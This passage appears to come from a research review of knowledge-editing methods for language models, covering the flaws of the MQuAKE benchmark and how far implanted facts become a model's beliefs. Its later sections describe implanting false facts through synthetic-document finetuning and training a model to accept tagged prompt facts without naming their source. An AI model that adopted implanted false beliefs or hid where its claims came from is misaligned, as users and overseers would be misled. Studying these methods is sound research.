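postEdit has a large advantage in preserving the original wording. Asked about the actor Marcel Maupi's nationality, ChatGPT answered in a full sentence; IKE cut this to "Italian.", while postEdit changed only the word "French". Its lead in making the edits succeed is small, and on direct CounterFact questions it scored lower for meaning than SERAC (92.5 against 94.6). The scores may slightly overstate postEdit's performance, because Song and colleagues selected its training examples with the same two tests they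 later used to evaluate it.

Training matters more than size for a post-editor. When ChatGPT was the post-editor without training for the task, the average score for meaning on CounterFact fell from 94.7 to 82.5, mainly because it changed answers to unrelated questions. A trained post-editor with 1.8 billion weights did better than GPT-4 without task training. But when the 7B post-editor's training data left out unrelated questions, its score on such questions fell from 99.4 to 4.7.

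Keeping the edit away from the black-box model also prevents refusals caused by the edit. With IKE, Llama 2 70B often refused to answer when an edit contradicted what it had learned. This doesn't happen with postEdit because it doesn't send the edit to the model.

A corrected sentence can still contain traces of the old fact. When an edit moved the band I Am Kloot from Manchester to Bilbao, the post-editor correctly changed "England" to "Spain" as well. But another edit moved Howard Glacier from Antarctica to Europe. ChatGPT had placed the glacier in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula, and the corrected answer placed it in "the northern part of the continent", which now means northern Europe. Neither the edit nor the original answer supports that location.

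## How well do these methods answer questions that depend on new facts?

Most accuracy figures for multi-hop editing come from one question set, MQuAKE. Its faults change the scores considerably, and researchers use it in ways that make many published scores impossible to compare.

### How a MQuAKE question comes about

Zhong, Wu and colleagues took 37 common relations from Wikidata, such as employer and head of government, and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia articles. From these they built chains of two to four facts. They discarded every chain containing a fact GPT-J could not recall, so that missing knowledge would not explain a wrong answer after editing. They then used GPT-3.5 to write three wordings of a question for each chain.

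MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual part, gives new objects to a random selection of each chain's facts, from one to all of them. Each new object must occur with the same relation elsewhere, and the edits must change the final answer. The dataset has 9,218 cases, each with a chain, its edits and three wordings of the question. Most studies use a sample of 3,000, called MQuAKE-3K, which averages three hops and two edits per chain.

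The temporal part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases, each with one real change between two Wikidata snapshots. Most differences between the snapshots were changes of classification, such as "encyclopedia" becoming "written work". Zhong, Wu and colleagues therefore kept only six relations, all about who holds a position, in which the changes were mostly real. These questions are easier, since three quarters have only two hops. With all edits in the store, MeLLo correctly answered 85.5% of them using text-davinci-003, compared with 30.9% of MQuAKE-CF using a later GPT-3.5 model.

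MQuAKE-T is also out of date. One of its edits replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. A model trained in 2026 has already learned about Sunak and his successor, so the edit would replace a newer fact with an older one.

The usual scoring rule is generous because it counts a case as correct if the model correctly answers any of the three wordings of the question. A model that got each wording right half the time, independently, would score 87.5%. Researchers also vary how many cases have their edits stored at once, usually from one case to all of them.

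### DeepEdit's results

Wang and colleagues, who scored only the first wording of each question, built MQuAKE-hard from 429 four-hop cases outside the 3,000, in which all four facts are edited. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the store held the edits of 100 cases:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 3K | Llama 2 7B, hard | GPT-3.5, 3K | GPT-3.5, hard | text-davinci-003, 3K | text-davinci-003, hard |
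|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.9 | 0.9 | – | – | – | – |
| IKE | 12.5 | 1.2 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| MeLLo | 16.3 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 3.7 | 32.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepEdit | 27.6 | 14.5 | 47.2 | 51.3 | 49.1 | 52.0 |

Before any edits, GPT-3.5 gave the original answers to 55.7% of the MQuAKE-3K questions. After the edits, its accuracy was within nine points of that figure with DeepEdit and almost 26 points below it with MeLLo.

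### Why the "hard" questions can be easier

With DeepEdit, GPT-3.5 did better on the hard set than on the ordinary one. Every hop in a hard chain has a matching fact in the store, so the model only has to generate the right subject and relation, and the program can replace whatever object it generates. In a mixed chain, some steps must come from the model's parametric knowledge, and any irrelevant fact the verifiers miss takes precedence over those steps.

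MeLLo benefits much less from a full set of edits, because the model must detect a conflict at each of the four hops. If the hops were independent, MeLLo's 3.7% would correspond to 44% success per hop, and DeepEdit's 51.3% to 85%. Llama 2 did worse on the hard set even with DeepEdit, probably because its weaker verifiers rejected the correct fact too often.

The scores on MQuAKE-2002 support this explanation. That set leaves out the 998 MQuAKE-3K cases whose expected answers conflict with other cases' edits. The conflict is almost always at a hop that the case itself leaves unedited, so most of the removed cases were chains that mix edited and unedited hops. The published averages imply that the removed cases had about 3.6 hops on average, two of them unedited, while the remaining cases average 2.7 hops, with only half a hop unedited.

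GPT-3.5 with DeepEdit scored 60.1% on the remaining cases, so it scored only about 21% on the removed ones. Contradictions explain part of the gap, but they are less common when the store holds edits from only 100 cases. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the question set, reports them in 14 of 100 edited cases. Even if DeepEdit got all of those wrong, it answered only about 37% of the other removed cases correctly. That is well below its score on the hard set, where the chains are longer. Unedited hops therefore seem to be a real weakness of DeepEdit that the cleaned question set largely hides.

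### What each constraint contributes

Wang and colleagues also removed one constraint at a time, again with 100 cases' edits in the store:

| Version of DeepEdit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All four constraints | 49.1 |
| Without pertinence | 46.6 |
| Without conciseness | 46.1 |
| Without receptiveness | 45.2 |
| Without coherence | 42.9 |

The table is labeled GPT-3.5, but its 49.1% baseline matches the score of text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5 scored 47.2% in the main results. Wang and colleagues may have run this test on text-davinci-003 or copied the wrong baseline. If the baseline should be 47.2%, removing pertinence lowers the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

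Coherence matters most with either baseline. Receptiveness, the constraint meant to keep outdated knowledge out, matters less than one might expect. The ranking favours stored facts, so it probably also keeps much of that knowledge out. Wang and colleagues did not report a test without the ranking or without backtracking.

### Questions that the edits should not affect

When the store held only edits from other cases, DeepEdit left GPT-3.5's accuracy on MQuAKE-3K almost unchanged (55.5%, compared with 55.7% without editing), while MeLLo lowered it to 54.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on CounterFact questions about neighbouring subjects. It scored 85.3% without editing, 84.1% with DeepEdit, 82.7% with MeLLo and 80.9% after weight editing with MEMIT.

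The MQuAKE test scores each case as if edits from other cases never changed the right answer, but they often do. The question in one case is which continent contains the country where the actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen, and the expected answer is Asia. An edit from another case makes him a citizen of the United States. A system that follows this edit should answer "North America", which the test marks as wrong.

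Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that editing 100 cases creates this kind of conflict in 2,013 of the other 2,900. A method that applied every relevant edit should therefore have scored far below 55.7%. Either Wang and colleagues filtered out the conflicting edits without mentioning it, or DeepEdit failed to apply many relevant edits. The CounterFact result doesn't have this problem, but it provides little evidence about multi-hop questions.

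### Errors in the question set

The audit found several kinds of error in MQuAKE-3K:

| Error | Cases affected |
|---|---|
| Another case's edit contradicts an unedited case | 2,013 when 100 cases are edited |
| Another case's edit contradicts an edited case | 14 when 100 are edited, 265 when 1,000 are, 998 when all 3,000 are |
| All three wordings leave out part of the chain | 672 |
| Two edits give the same fact different objects | 3 |
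| Duplicate cases | 4 |

Most studies test only edited cases, so the 2,013 conflicts don't affect their scores. The 998 conflicts affect any score measured with all edits in the store. Incomplete question wordings matter at every store size. For example, one chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three wordings ask only about Mohler's own religion. If an edit gives him a new employer, the question gives a system no cue to look for it.

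Zhong, Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite all the questions. They also wrote a program that hides the few edits contradicting a given case while the system answers it. This works only with a fact store, because nobody can remove an edit from a model's weights for a single question. For weight editing, they selected 6,334 cases that don't conflict with one another.

With all 3,000 cases edited, the repairs raised the score of GWalk, the audit's own editing method, from 39.6% to 71.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all of the gain came from removing conflicts between edited cases. However, with 100 cases edited, the same repair raised accuracy on those cases from 38% to 70%, although the audit had found conflicts in only 14 of 100. Something besides corrected answers must have contributed to that increase, and the paper doesn't explain what.

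Faulty labels also hide differences between methods. With Vicuna 7B, an older open model, and 1,000 edited cases, repairing the labels raised GWalk's score from 36.1% to 57.4% but MeLLo's only from 14.4% to 14.6%. Bad labels had little effect on MeLLo's score because it gets most questions wrong anyway.

In 2024, Zhong, Wu and colleagues corrected the 3,000 cases, removing the conflicts between edited cases. According to the audit, the corrected version still contains 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates. Researchers still use it, for example in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of weight editing, and *HyperPatch* (2026).

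### GWalk and the re-run of older methods

GWalk keeps the model frozen and stores the edits as a graph. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", it works as follows:

1. The program extracts the subject, Twitter, and the model lists the relations to follow: chief executive officer, then country of citizenship.
2. The program searches the graph for an entity similar to "Twitter". If it finds one, it looks for a link from that entity similar to "chief executive officer". Both matches must exceed a similarity threshold.
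3. If the graph has a matching edit, its object becomes the answer to this hop. Here that is Parag Agrawal. Otherwise the program uses the model's own answer.
4. That answer becomes the subject for the next relation.

On the same question, MeLLo retrieved an edit that makes Steve Jobs the chief executive of CBS. The edit resembled the subquestion but was about the wrong company, and the model continued with Elon Musk. GWalk avoids this kind of mistake by matching the subject before the relation. GWalk also doesn't prompt the model to accept or reject the edit, so the model cannot reject a fact that the search has found.

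The table shows results on the repaired 3,000 cases, in percent:

| Model | Method | 100 edited: edited cases | 100 edited: other cases | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MeLLo | 2.0 | below 1 | 2.3 |
| | DeepEdit | 11.0 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| | GWalk | 67.0 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MeLLo | 34.0 | 40.2 | 23.1 |
| | DeepEdit | 5.0 | 30.6 | 5.4 |
| | GWalk | 65.0 | 65.3 | 66.7 |

Over all 3,000 cases, with 100 of them edited, DeepEdit scored 17.3% with Llama 3 and 29.8% with Qwen2.5. It scored below 1% with Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B because those models did not follow the format of the examples in its prompt. Llama 3 also failed to follow the format of MeLLo's examples. Such scores depend more on how well a small model copies a format than on how well the method handles new facts.

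The re-run shows that DeepEdit's lead over MeLLo depends on the model, since MeLLo did better with Qwen2.5. It does not contradict DeepEdit's 47.2% with GPT-3.5, because it did not include a GPT model. Yiwei Wang and Kai-Wei Chang co-wrote both DeepEdit and the audit, so the re-run doesn't look like a careless test of a rival method.

GWalk's lead may be smaller outside MQuAKE. Every MQuAKE question is a chain of triples built from the same few relations, which suits a method that turns questions into lists of relations. Zhong, Lu and colleagues give an example of a question that doesn't fit this pattern, which asks for an actor in a Marvel film whose first and last names have the same initial. A knowledge graph is unlikely to have a relation for matching initials.

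### One method, two very different scores

In Wang and colleagues' tests, IKE with Llama 2 7B answered 12.5% of the MQuAKE-3K questions. Bi and colleagues report 85.4% for IKE with the same model and question set. The main difference is what the model received:

| Edits available for each question | Wang and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question's own | – | 85.4 |
| Those of 100 cases | 12.5 | – |
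| Those of all cases | 6.2 | 20.7 |

With all edits in the store, Bi and colleagues' score fell by 65 points on MQuAKE-3K, and from 88.9% to 2.3% on the hard set. Prompts also matter. Even with all edits available, Bi and colleagues' score is more than three times Wang and colleagues', probably in part because Bi and colleagues gave IKE multi-hop examples and asked the model to write out its reasoning.

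Other studies use the name MQuAKE for a different measurement. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) counts a case as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule to a sample of 200 cases. A model can pass this test without producing the right answer. For example, if it gives the new answer a probability of 2%, the old one 1% and a third answer 60%, it passes but writes the third answer.

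A fair comparison needs the same model, fact store, question set, prompts and scoring. A ranking based on the numbers in the papers' abstracts would mostly reflect differences in these conditions.

### Training a model to use new facts

The highest recent scores come from methods that train the model. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Reason-KE. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5 7B to restate the supplied facts, decide which are relevant, apply or ignore them, and then reason to an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, generated the training examples. After this training, new facts go into the prompt, so the model can stay frozen.

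In the tests, each prompt contained the facts needed to answer the question, sometimes with irrelevant ones added. Reason-KE averaged 90.2%, compared with 72.6% for the next-best method. But Wu and colleagues trained Reason-KE on all 9,218 cases of MQuAKE-CF and tested it on a set of 3,000. They write that the two sets don't overlap, but Zhong, Wu and colleagues describe the 3,000 as a sample of the 9,218, so the model seems to have seen the test questions and answers during training.

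The overlap is more worrying because Reason-KE's lead was much smaller on other questions. It beat EditCoT, another method that relies on training, by 47 points on MQuAKE but by only 0.2 to 5.3 points on three parts of DUNE, a separate set of editing tasks.

Wu and colleagues also found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, one of the supplied facts already contains the final answer. Reason-KE scored about 97% on these cases with or without irrelevant facts, which they take as evidence that it doesn't rely on finding the answer in the prompt. Their overall scores suggest that it does. They imply that on the other 1,148 cases, where the model had to work out the answer itself, accuracy fell from about 89% without irrelevant facts to 73% with the largest number of them.

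*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called CoT2Edit on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The method first trains each model on about 2,000 worked examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. When the trained model is in use, CoT2Edit retrieves stored facts and adds them to the prompt. The three models scored between 92.0% and 92.7% on multi-hop MQuAKE questions, compared with 78.7% to 84.3% for the best other method on each model.

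Fu and colleagues separated training and test cases more carefully, removing any overlap in entities and relations. But their test looks unusually easy, since ROME scored between 60% and 70% on it and averaged less than 9% in Wu and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues' scoring formula gives the model all the edits a question needs, but elsewhere they describe a search that returns only the closest fact, which would often be too little for a question with several edits. It is unclear which of these two setups the 92% refers to.

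The training raised Llama 3 8B's success on direct CounterFact edits from 55.1% to 93.6%. It also lowered locality on zsRE from 100% to 73.1%, so the trained model changed answers it should have left alone. A company could accept that drop for an open model it runs itself, but customers of a black-box service usually can't train the model at all.

### No results for current frontier models

There appear to be no published MQuAKE results for current frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Research from 2026 still uses much smaller or older models. He et al. used GPT-J, which dates from 2021, and the largest model in CoT2Edit has 14 billion parameters.

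The most capable model in the tests described here is probably DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, which Wu and colleagues used to run MeLLo. With only the relevant facts in the store, it correctly answered 80.9% of two-hop questions, 40.3% of three-hop questions and 9.3% of four-hop questions. The average is about 44%, below the 52.1% that Zhong, Wu and colleagues reported for MeLLo with GPT-3.5. The tests used different prompts and possibly different versions of the questions, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are worse at editing, but it does suggest that the strength of the model alone isn't enough to predict a method's score.

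DeepEdit might also be less useful for current models, because they could read the whole store in the prompt. A useful test would compare DeepEdit and GWalk with this approach on the repaired questions. It would also need newly invented edits, because MQuAKE's questions and answers have been public since 2023 and may be in the models' training data.

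## Does the model use the new fact, or only say it?

MQuAKE scores count correct answers, but a system can give the answer that an edit implies in several ways. It may say the new fact without the fact affecting the answer. It may use the fact to reach the answer, although the model would drop the fact as soon as a user objected. Or the model may believe the fact, which here means that it treats the fact, in both its behavior and its internal representations, like anything else it learned in training.

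### What a reasoning chain can show

In the worked example about *1984*, the program inserted the edited facts about Orwell and Bucharest, and the model concluded "North America". That chain supports the three claims to very different degrees:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the chain offers |
|---|---|---|
| The system said the fact | The fact appears in the text | Certainty, because the program copied it there |
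| The answer depends on the fact | A different fact leads to a correspondingly different answer | A hint |
| The model believes the fact | The model uses it in other tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it like facts from training | Nothing |

After the program inserted the sentence naming Bucharest, the model's next proposal was about Bucharest instead of London. The inserted sentence evidently affected what the model wrote, which is a hint that it uses the new fact. The last step is less informative, because a model that merely repeated the latest place name would also write "North America".

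A correct answer can't show whether the model used the new fact if the old fact leads to the same answer. For example, Starmer and Burnham are both British, so asking for the British prime minister's nationality doesn't reveal which of them the model relied on. MQuAKE avoids this problem because its edits must change the final answer, but real updates often leave it unchanged.

The rejected steps are better evidence of what the model believes than the finished chain is. In the example, both rejected steps, that Orwell died in London and that Bucharest is in Europe, came from the model's parametric knowledge. A program that saves only the finished chain loses this evidence.

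### Right answers from wrong steps

Some systems reach the right answer without even writing the right steps. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, give the example of a question about the continent of Lionel Messi's football club. The model uses one outdated fact and one that doesn't exist, and still ends with the expected answer. To detect such cases, they introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right:

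$$\text{Hop-Acc} = \operatorname{mean}_{Q}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\langle \hat o_1, \ldots, \hat o_n\rangle = \langle o_1^*, \ldots, o_n^*\rangle\big]$$

Here $\hat o_i$ is the answer the model wrote for hop $i$, and $o_i^*$ is the answer that follows from the edits.

Their own method, PokeMQA, resembles MeLLo but doesn't ask the frozen model to detect conflicts. Two small trained classifiers decide whether a stored edit answers a subquestion. The table shows results in percent when the store held only one question's edits at a time:

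| Model | Method | MQuAKE-3K: final answer | MQuAKE-3K: every hop | MQuAKE-T: final answer | MQuAKE-T: every hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MeLLo | 33.6 | 9.9 | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| | PokeMQA | 44.1 | 30.6 | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 57.4 | 28.8 | 88.1 | 52.8 |
| | PokeMQA | 67.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |

With Llama 2, MeLLo answered almost every MQuAKE-T question correctly but almost never followed the right steps. Gu and colleagues found that it was taking shortcuts, probably because a store with a single edit returns that edit for every subquestion. On MQuAKE-T the new office holder is often the final answer, so the model can copy it from the edit. When the store held all 96 different edits, accuracy fell to 62.6%.

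Hop-wise accuracy is strict because a model fails if it combines two hops in one step, even if doing so is sensible. But it is too easy in one respect for step-level editing, because the program itself writes the edited hops. If all four facts in a question are edited, DeepEdit could get every hop right with little help from the model.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, found a similar gap in a model they had trained to reason from supplied facts. They started with worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, adding one kind of reward at a time. These are their scores for Qwen2.5 7B on MQuAKE-3K, in percent:

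| Training | Final answer right | Right number of subquestions | Subquestions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Plus reward for the final answer | 94.7 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Plus reward for the format | 95.6 | 39.8 | 29.7 |
| Plus reward for the number of subquestions | 95.4 | 90.2 | 78.2 |
| All rewards | 95.5 | 94.9 | 87.2 |

Rewarding only the final answer produced 94.7% correct answers with 16.3% correct intermediate answers. Wu and colleagues say that this reward makes the reasoning collapse, but the scores for the steps were already about as low before it. The low scores also don't all reflect false steps. Correct subanswers jumped from 29.7% to 78.2% when the only new reward was for the number of subquestions, so many earlier chains had probably just divided the question differently. Still, final accuracy stayed within a point across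 the last four rows while the scores for the steps changed enormously. It is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a chain. (The training questions come from MQuAKE-CF, so the doubts about overlap with the test questions apply here too.)

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the edit either. In one example from Wu and colleagues, an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer is headquartered. The older Reason-KE model applied the edit, then placed NASA's headquarters in Houston instead of Washington. No edit concerned NASA's headquarters, so the model used the new fact correctly and made an ordinary mistake at the next hop. Wu and colleagues instead present the error as parametric knowledge overriding the new fact.

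### Swapping the fact

A direct test of dependence is to change the inserted fact and see whether the answer follows. Let $A(f)$ be the system's answer when the program inserts fact $f$, and $T(f)$ the answer that logically follows from $f$. For two facts $f$ and $f'$ with $T(f) \neq T(f')$, the answer depends on the fact in the right way if

$$A(f) = T(f) \quad \text{and} \quad A(f') = T(f')$$

Suppose the program inserts "George Orwell died in Nairobi" instead of the Bucharest fact. The answer should change to Africa. If it remains North America or becomes Europe, something other than the inserted fact is producing it. If it becomes Asia, the swap has disturbed the reasoning, but this isn't evidence that the model used the fact. As a control, the program can also swap an irrelevant fact, such as moving Berlin from Asia to Africa, which should not change the answer.

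Swapping the fact in DeepEdit's store tests the whole system, including the search and the verifiers. Swapping it only in the chain tests the model, but the checks have to be off, because the program might otherwise retrieve the original Bucharest fact and undo the swap. Neither test of DeepEdit appears to have been published.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran the test on reasoning that models had written themselves. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a list of facts about made-up entities and asked questions that required using two to six of them in sequence. The model wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers then replaced one of these results with another entity, cut off the text after it and let the model continue. In 88.2% of 873 cases, the answer changed to the one that followed from the replacement. This is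 encouraging for step-level editing, especially because the prompt still contained the original fact, which contradicted the altered step.

In a second version, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane left the text unchanged and replaced only the hidden states at the step with states from a run in which the step named the other entity. The answer changed to the predicted target in 76.9% of 851 cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced states at a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much a stated step contributes to the answer. In knowledge editing, however, the program changes the text, so the figure from the text edits is more relevant. The 76.9% may also be too low, because the layers below the replaced one had still processed the original word.

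The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended much less on its written steps. In the hidden-state version, its rate fell from 68% on two-hop questions to 30% on six-hop questions.

### When a model can do without the step

Made-up entities have an important advantage in such a test because the model has no parametric knowledge about them. An edit usually has to override an answer the model already has.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied this situation on ordinary questions. They took solutions in which Gemma 2 9B had reached the right answer, introduced an error into one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning). In the other cases it corrected the altered step or ignored it.

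Jia and Mu count it as an error when the model follows a step it did not write, but an editor wants the model to do this. It did so least on the questions that were easiest for it. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". A model trained to reason at length also followed altered steps less often.

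These rates don't transfer directly to editing, because the altered steps were mistakes, some of them crude, and no program checked what the model wrote next. But the trend is worrying, because the more easily a model can answer a question from parametric knowledge, the less an inserted step may influence the answer. DeepEdit's checks offer some protection, although none of them tests whether the conclusion follows from the chain.

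The written reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes checking for such omissions by changing the factors that the reasoning names as decisive and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Similarly, every sentence in an edited chain might come from the store or agree with it while the old facts still partly determine which conclusion the model chooses.

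### How deep does an implanted fact go?

A model may give an answer that depends on a new fact while still treating that fact as false. People can reason from a premise for the sake of argument, and language models can do something similar when a prompt supplies the premise.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a measure called **belief depth**, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in training. It covers whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the fact under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether its hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

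They tested 24 false facts, which fall into four groups:

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

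Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods:

- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and they used the most effective one.
- For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.
- For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook passages that treat it as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

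**Generality** was tested with tasks that don't mention the false fact but should come out differently if the model relies on it. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Across the 24 facts, prompting and SDF usually led the model to apply the false fact, except for egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and it might implant only one aspect of a fact.

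AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage here because it changes links between a subject and an object, while these facts were whole stories. Giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. Training SDF on paraphrases of a single description, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but considerably worse for indirect ones.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep the false fact when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. With SDF, the model kept most facts apart from some egregious ones, and sometimes tried to convince the second model. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, and AlphaEdit also did badly.

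Telling a prompted model to distrust false information leaves it with two conflicting instructions in its context, and following the newer one is reasonable whatever the model "believes". The debate is a fairer test of prompting, and prompted models often abandoned the new fact there too.

Another experiment helps separate belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues openly told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but badly once it also had to scrutinize its reasoning. SDF models did not show that drop. Longer reasoning didn't undo SDF either. Up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, whereas the reasoning model edited with AlphaEdit drifted away from its edits.

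However, belief in this sense can be partial. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The third set of tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes mostly classified false facts implanted by prompting or SDF as true and the real versions as false, again except for the most egregious implanted facts.

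They then trained stricter, adversarial probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. These probes learned from other implanted facts, both true and false, so they could use any signal that distinguished the false ones. The probes identified most implanted facts as false, including the prompted ones. They missed only the most plausible SDF facts: all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may be detecting some quirk of the generated documents, so a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact.

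### Can a model believe what its prompt tells it?

SDF requires a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model once so that it would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. Each training example contained a false fact in the tags, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. Most of their tests used Qwen3-8B.

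The main measure, the belief rate, counts a response only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as the fact's source, even in the reasoning. Before this training, the model scored 0.09 on simple questions, and when it went along with a tagged fact in the related tasks, it almost always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the belief rate on new facts to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86.

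Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model internally registered the facts as false by using a Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states from the middle layers into associated words. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". At the end of the tags, before the model had written anything, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After the training, the average for false facts was 0.013.

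They also told each model twice that it was mistaken. The trained model asserted the false fact at the start and still held it after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The first question asked whether the statement was accurate, so the original model may have rejected many of the false facts before the first objection.

Sutradhar and Roger are cautious about these results, for good reasons:

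- The same generator produced the training facts and the main test facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the belief rate rose only to about 0.6 with 4,000 training facts, against about 0.76 on their own.
- A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the scores, but it directly rewarded the model for not naming the prompt. It could have taught the model to keep quiet about its source without changing what it believed.
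- A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time after training, but did so without naming the source at most 20% of the time. It was mostly following the tag.

The lens results leave room for doubt too. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less sensitive to falsehoods in prompts generally. A fact's count before the reinforcement learning did not predict whether the trained model would retain it.

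For prompted models without special training, the two studies' results partly conflict. Slocum and colleagues' standard probes classified prompted facts as true, while the lens showed signs that the model treated them as false. The studies used different models and prompts, and a single sentence between tags is much less persuasive than the best of 20 prompts written to convince. Both studies found that prompted models often abandon a false fact when challenged.

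### What carries over to decoding-time editing

Neither study tested constrained decoding. No published work appears to measure belief depth for DeepEdit, masks or contrastive methods, so most claims about them are inference.

A frozen model's weights still hold the old fact, so the old answer returns in any new conversation without the fact store. After weight editing, by contrast, Xie and colleagues needed particular prompts to bring old answers back.

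If the program stops mid-conversation, the corrected chain is still in the context, so the model is in much the same position as one given the fact in a prompt. It will probably use the fact in its next answers, perhaps attribute it to the earlier text, and often drop it if the user objects.

Part of Sutradhar and Roger's lens experiment closely resembles the case of an inserted step. The original model seldom wrote as if the false facts were true, so they had it process responses the trained model had written. Words for falsity still appeared in the original model's hidden states. An edited fact that DeepEdit copies into a chain might have a similar effect, at least when it is as implausible as many of the facts they used.

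*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) comes closest to testing this during decoding. While 19 open models answered simple questions, a program replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and each model continued from the altered text. In all 19, the tokens after a replacement became less predictable on average. Yet in fewer than 0.1% of replies, the model stated that a word had been replaced. Some models mentioned the odd word but tended to explain it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question.

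This shows that a model can continue from inserted text, and be measurably affected by it, without reporting that anything is wrong. It doesn't show that the model recognizes interference, since a stray "scarf" makes any sentence harder to continue. A fluent sentence about Orwell's death is also very different from a stray word. Most replies in Cetoli's test became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which doesn't happen when DeepEdit adds a fact.

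A system can also resist a user's argument when the model inside it does not. Suppose a user tells DeepEdit that Orwell died in London, and the model starts to give that answer. If the program is still running, the receptiveness check should reject the new step for contradicting the store, however persuasive the argument. The answer would then stay stable even though the model alone would have switched to London. This protection depends on the verifier, and a verifier that reads the user's argument might accept it too.

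### When saying it is enough

Many uses don't require the model to hold the new fact as a belief. A customer who asks a shop's assistant about the refund period needs the current period, and the shop needs to know which entry the answer came from. If the program looks up the period every time, it matters little whether the model would argue for it in a debate.

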